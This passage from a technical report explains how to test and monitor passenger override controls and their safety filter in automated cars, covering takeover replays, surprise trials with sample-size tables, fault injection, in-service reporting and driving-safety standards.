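| Replay past takeovers in simulation | How often trained drivers prevented a crash, caused one or made no difference | Real manoeuvres that alarmed somebody |
| Trials with ordinary people | s, and which inputs the filter accepts | Recordings of real human inputs |
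| Fault injection | Whether justified overrides get through when the car's data are wrong | A list of faults for the car to log |
| Monitoring in service | p and f, and whether the earlier results hold | New takeovers and refusals to replay |

### Replaying past takeovers

When a trained operator takes over from a test car, nobody sees what the car would have done. Companies therefore simulate it. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe Waymo's method:

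1. Engineers give the simulator the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, along with its sensor recordings. The simulator runs the software version that the car was using.
2. It calculates the car's path for the next few seconds.
3. It compares that path with the recorded movements of everyone else. If they never overlap, the takeover prevented no contact.
4. If they do overlap, the simulator replaces the other road user's recorded movement with a modelled reaction, and checks again.
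5. If the two still touch, engineers estimate the likely injuries from the speed and angle of impact.

The fourth step matters because other people react to the car. Suppose the car slows for a pedestrian on the pavement, but the operator decides that the pedestrian won't cross and speeds up again, so the driver behind never has to brake. A replay without the override that kept the following car's recorded speed would show it hitting the slower simulated car, although a real driver would probably have braked.

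The study counted 47 contacts over 6.1 million miles in the Phoenix area, nearly all driven in 2019 with an operator on board. Twenty of the contacts were real, and the other 27 happened only in simulation because the operator had taken over and avoided them. In two of the real collisions, the takeover had made the impact milder. The study classed those two by their worse simulated outcomes, so it reports 18 actual contacts and 29 simulated ones. Airbags went off in three of the 18 and would probably have gone off in five of the 29. Waymo expected none of the 47 to cause severe injuries.

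More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact, which implies over 27,000 takeovers, or at least one every 226 miles. The study counted every time the automated mode switched off, so most takeovers had nothing to do with safety. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns against measuring safety by the takeover rate, and separates takeovers that the car requests from those the driver starts when the car has detected no problem. Someone testing an override needs data on the second kind.

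These figures describe Waymo's 2019 software and are out of date. Waymo has since reconstructed 72 fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, and simulated its own car in place of the vehicles involved. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2026) describes simulated tests in which another road user creates a sudden conflict. Both are relevant to how often the driving system fails, but neither shows what happens when a person overrides it.

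### When the company builds the simulator

The simulated car runs the software under test, but Waymo also wrote the models of the other road users, which are proprietary. In one case from 2019, a car was coming towards the Waymo in the wrong lane late at night. Waymo assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to swerve, so in the simulation the Waymo stopped and the other car hit it at 29 mph. That assumption counted against the company, but a different one would have removed the collision from the record, and an outsider couldn't easily check either.

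The models also gave a single response to each situation. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that real reaction times vary enough to decide whether a collision happens, and call their simulations informative but not definitive. Small errors also matter because contacts are so rare. If the simulator were wrong in one replay out of 1,000, it would make at least 27 mistakes in its more than 27,000 replays, about as many as the contacts it found.

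Waymo (2026) describes a learned model that can replay a recorded drive along a different route. Older methods break down there because the cameras never recorded the view. Waymo's model generates what is missing, so part of the evidence is predicted rather than recorded. In Axios' *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world* (2026), Missy Cummings called using simulated data both to build and to validate such models "the ultimate in hubris", and Philip Koopman asked where the ground truth was.

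One way to check a simulator's realism is to run the same scenario on a real road and in the simulator. Waabi, which develops driving systems, argues that comparing overall statistics, such as average speeds, can't show whether a simulator is realistic enough for validation. Its chief executive, Raquel Urtasun, told Axios that its simulator scored 99.7% for realism in paired tests. The company itself measured this score, which reflects how similarly its car drives in the two settings, not the share of near-crashes that the simulator gets right.

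A tester can check a company's simulator more directly by starting replays at random moments when nobody took over, because the simulated outcome can then be compared with the recorded one. The tester should also vary the other drivers' reaction times and report how often contact occurs, not just whether it occurs. Someone outside the company should choose which takeovers to replay and run them again with a second set of road-user models.

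Testers must also use the replays to look for crashes that takeovers caused, as Waymo says happened with the motorcyclist in 2018. Otherwise they will find only reasons to keep the override. The method also suits remote staff. Testers could replay the occasions, analysed in *Learning from Disengagements* (2025), when a safety driver in the car overrode a remote driver by moving the steering wheel or pressing a pedal.

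### Trials with people who don't expect anything

Replays show how trained operators intervene, but a tester has to surprise some passengers to learn what they do. The participants should resemble the people who will ride in the car, including older people, non-drivers and regular robotaxi users, since most of the experiments described earlier used young, licensed drivers.

Each participant rides for perhaps half an hour, reading or using a phone, before one event occurs. For half of them, chosen at random, the car fails, for example by swerving into the oncoming lane to avoid a cyclist who isn't there. For the others, it makes the same swerve to avoid a real cyclist and has room to get back. The two events should look alike to the participant until they have to act, or the trial will show only that people can spot an obvious difference. Some cars should have the filter switched off so that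 the tester can see its effect.

A test can measure each participant's surprised response only once. After one alarming swerve, people watch the road, keep their hands near the wheel and expect another, as Mole's participants did after dozens of failures. Later events can show whether people learn to trust the car, but not how they react when surprised.

Before the trials start, the tester has to define a harmful input, for example one that would cause a collision if the car obeyed it. A nervous touch on the brake with nobody behind doesn't count. If the filter accepted 5% of harmful inputs, the chance that it would refuse n independent ones in a row would be 0.95ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at n = 59 (about 4.8%). So if the filter refuses 59 out of 59, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that its false acceptance rate is below 5%.

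| Claim, with 95% confidence | Trials needed if there are no errors | Trials needed if there is one error |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptance rate below 13.5% (the break-even rate in the earlier example) | 21 | 34 |
| False acceptance rate below 5% | 59 | 93 |
| False acceptance rate below 1% | 299 | 473 |
| More than 90% of justified overrides accepted | 29 | 46 |

The last row is essential because a filter that refused everything would pass the other three. The tester must also fix the number of trials in advance, because someone who sees an error at trial 40 and keeps recruiting until the total looks good can no longer claim 95% confidence.

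Each of the 59 trials needs a harmful input from a different person, so the tester has to recruit many more than 59 people. If, for illustration, a quarter of participants make a harmful input during the correct swerve and half try to correct the real failure, the tester needs about 236 people for the harmful inputs and another 58 for the 29 justified overrides. The total of 294 is more than three times the 83 people in Oh and colleagues' filter experiment. Sun and colleagues collected 1,312 takeovers, but from only 41 drivers, so those takeovers don't count as independent trials.

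Even this trial would support a claim about only one kind of swerve. It would also provide little information about c, because if a panic intervention causes a crash 2% of the time, a tester needs 149 interventions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash. A cheaper method is to record each person's input and replay it in simulation with different traffic around the car. Testers can also use the recordings to test new versions of the filter, but the recordings can't show how a person would have reacted to a wheel that resisted their steering.

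Most of the trials have to be run in a simulator, because no ethics board would let a tester steer passengers at a real van. A smaller group should repeat the same events on a closed track, with foam obstacles and a hidden safety driver, to show how much the simulator's lack of real danger affects behavior. If the two groups behave differently, the tester should trust the track results. Participants have to consent beforehand to the possibility of being startled, which makes them a little less surprised. Children shouldn't take part in the frightening trials, so the maker will have to rely on a stop request for them, which a tester can try out without frightening them.

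### Fault injection

In the trials, the car's data are wrong in only a few planned ways. Fault injection means deliberately corrupting the car's data or computers to see what happens. *FaultGene* (2026) describes a test rig that feeds a simulated road to real driving hardware. The researchers delay sensor data, shift the recorded position and angle of the sensors, and flip individual bits in the processors, then let the errors spread through the driving software.

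The choice of faults to test matters as much as the test rig. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) presents a tool that searches for camera and lidar faults that make a car drive dangerously. The tool keeps the most promising faults and varies them. It found safety violations in the driving system Apollo, and physical experiments supported the findings. This kind of search could catch a weakness like the one on Qantas Flight 72, whose computers could handle a single false spike but not spikes 1.2 seconds apart.

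Both projects test the driving system alone. To test an override, the tester injects a fault and then replays a human input recorded during the trials. The faults must include misreadings of the road as well as broken equipment. The tester can create misreadings by adding objects to the car's picture of the road or deleting them.

| Fault | Human input | The design passes if |
|---|---|---|
| A false cyclist in the camera data only | Steering back into the lane | The filter lets it through |
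| The same false cyclist in camera and radar data | Steering back into the lane | The filter gives way within its time limit |
| A real pedestrian missing from all the data | Full press on the brake | The car brakes as hard as its cap allows |
| Sensor data arriving 0.2 seconds late | Steering around a real obstacle | The filter allows for positions that are 3 metres out of date at 15 m/s |
| The main computer and network link switched off | Stop button | A separate controller stops the car |
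| Each fault above except the last | A harmful pull towards a real cyclist | The filter refuses it |

A design can pass the third test even if the car hits the pedestrian, so the tester should record the impact speed as well as the verdict, and the maker should use that speed to reconsider the cap. The tester should list results for faults the car detected separately from those for faults it missed, because a good average could hide a filter that always blocks the person when the car misses its own fault. The pass rate doesn't show how often the design would work on the road, because the tester's chosen faults differ from those that occur there.

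### Monitoring in service

Crash statistics won't show whether an override helps. In the worked example, the filtered override prevents a net 0.034 crashes per million miles. IIHS found a rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo. At that baseline rate, comparing fleets with and without the override would take about 17 billion miles per fleet to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Waymo's driverless cars have covered 271 million miles in total. The maker instead has to count overrides and replay each one to judge whether it was justified.

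For testing, the car should keep the fuller record proposed earlier for settling blame, which covers the 30 seconds before and after each input, and add the state of the monitor. It should also log refused inputs, stop requests, and the miles driven with someone on board.

American crash reporting captures only some of the effects of overrides. NHTSA's crash-reporting order treats a driving system as engaged even if someone tried and failed to switch it on in the 30 seconds before the crash. A similar window after an override would keep a crash on the driving system's record even if a passenger had touched the wheel. But crash reports can't cover overrides that prevented crashes. Consumer Reports (2026) asked NHTSA to collect more context, including whether the system failed, prompted someone to intervene or used remote help, and how many miles it had driven.

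| Event | What the maker reports | What should trigger a redesign |
|---|---|---|
| The filter refuses or weakens an input | Monthly count, with miles | One refusal that replay shows would have prevented a crash |
| The filter accepts a harmful input | Monthly count, with miles | More cases than chance would explain |
| A crash within 30 seconds of an override or a refusal | Individual report within days | Replay shows that the filter or the override caused it |
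| A passenger asks to stop | Monthly count, with the time each stop took | A car ignores a request or exceeds its time limit |
| Remote staff change what the car was going to do | Monthly count | The car accepts a dangerous answer, as it did at the school bus in Austin |

Before the cars go into service, the maker needs to decide how many filter errors would be more than chance would explain. With the illustrative 20 panic interventions per million miles and a 5% false acceptance rate, it should expect three accepted harmful inputs in three million miles. Eight or more would occur by chance only about 1% of the time, so eight is a reasonable trigger. Wrongly refused overrides should be far rarer. If there are 0.2 genuine failures per million miles and the filter refuses 10% of justified overrides, a wrongful refusal would occur about every 50 million miles. At that rate, the chance of a confirmed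 case in the first three million miles is only about 6%.

The filter should also go through the fault tests again when a software update changes how the car perceives the road or when the car starts driving on new roads.

### What the standards ask about human intervention

The main standard for cars without drivers is UL 4600, from the American safety organisation UL. It covers the safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a vehicle is acceptably safe. UL (2023) assumes that the car drives with no human supervision. It covers whether the car hands over control correctly, but not whether the person can cope afterwards. In one of its examples, a car is meant to give a driver ten seconds' warning. The standard covers cases where the car gives less warning, or where a faulty brake control keeps the driver from regaining control at the intended moment. It doesn't cover whether ten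 seconds is enough, or whether pressing the brake is a safe way to take over.

A maker can therefore satisfy UL 4600 without showing that its override reduces harm. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2022) did add a clause on "unconditional on demand and safe egress" for an authorised operator or occupant, which is close to a right to stop the car and get out.

ISO 26262 covers equipment faults, and ISO 21448 covers misreadings and similar shortcomings. ISO 26262 rates a hazard partly by its controllability, which is how likely the people involved are to avoid the harm. A robotaxi maker should assume that passengers won't help. ISO 21448 requires the maker to consider foreseeable misuse, which would include a panicked grab at the wheel. Neither standard sets a maximum false acceptance rate. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) calls both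 insufficient for Levels 3 to 5 and recommends UL 4600 and the newer ISO 5083 to fill the gap.

The UN's rules on driving systems require more monitoring. Besides the in-service reports described earlier, the version the UN forum approved in June requires makers to store safety data and show that their virtual tests are credible, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the draft gave disabling the manual controls during automated driving as an example of a safeguard against misuse. That would favour a folded or disconnected wheel over a filtered one. But Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft set no numerical performance requirements.

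The planned American standard is years away. NHTSA is funding a three-year, $5 million consortium called A2SCEND to gather data for the first performance standards for driving systems, but the agency's announcement doesn't mention human intervention. Industry and consumer groups are both pressing for measurable tests. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) objected that the UN's comparison with a human driver lacks objective criteria, and Consumer Reports made much the same complaint.

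Safe Autonomy's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* confirms that a company need not show its safety case to the public or any third party, so a judge may need a legal power or a contract to see the evidence. Consumer Reports warns that safety cases could become "unreviewed self-attestations" without independent assessment.

### Evidence a judge should demand

- Definitions of a genuine failure and a harmful input, with pass marks, all dated before the tests began.
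- Replays of past takeovers that count the crashes people caused as well as those they prevented, with an outsider's road-user models and the simulator's error rate on drives whose outcome is known.
- At least 59 harmful inputs from 59 surprised people, none accepted, for each kind of manoeuvre where the maker claims a false acceptance rate below 5%.
- At least 29 justified overrides, none refused, for a claim that more than 90% get through.
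- The ages, driving experience and activities of the participants, and the number who did nothing.
- Fault-injection results that separate the faults the car detected from those it missed.
- A demonstration that the stop control works with the main computer and the network switched off.
- Access to the in-service log, the numbers that trigger a redesign, and the name of the person who can order one.
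- The harm formula worked out with the measured values, and again with the least favourable values that the data allow.
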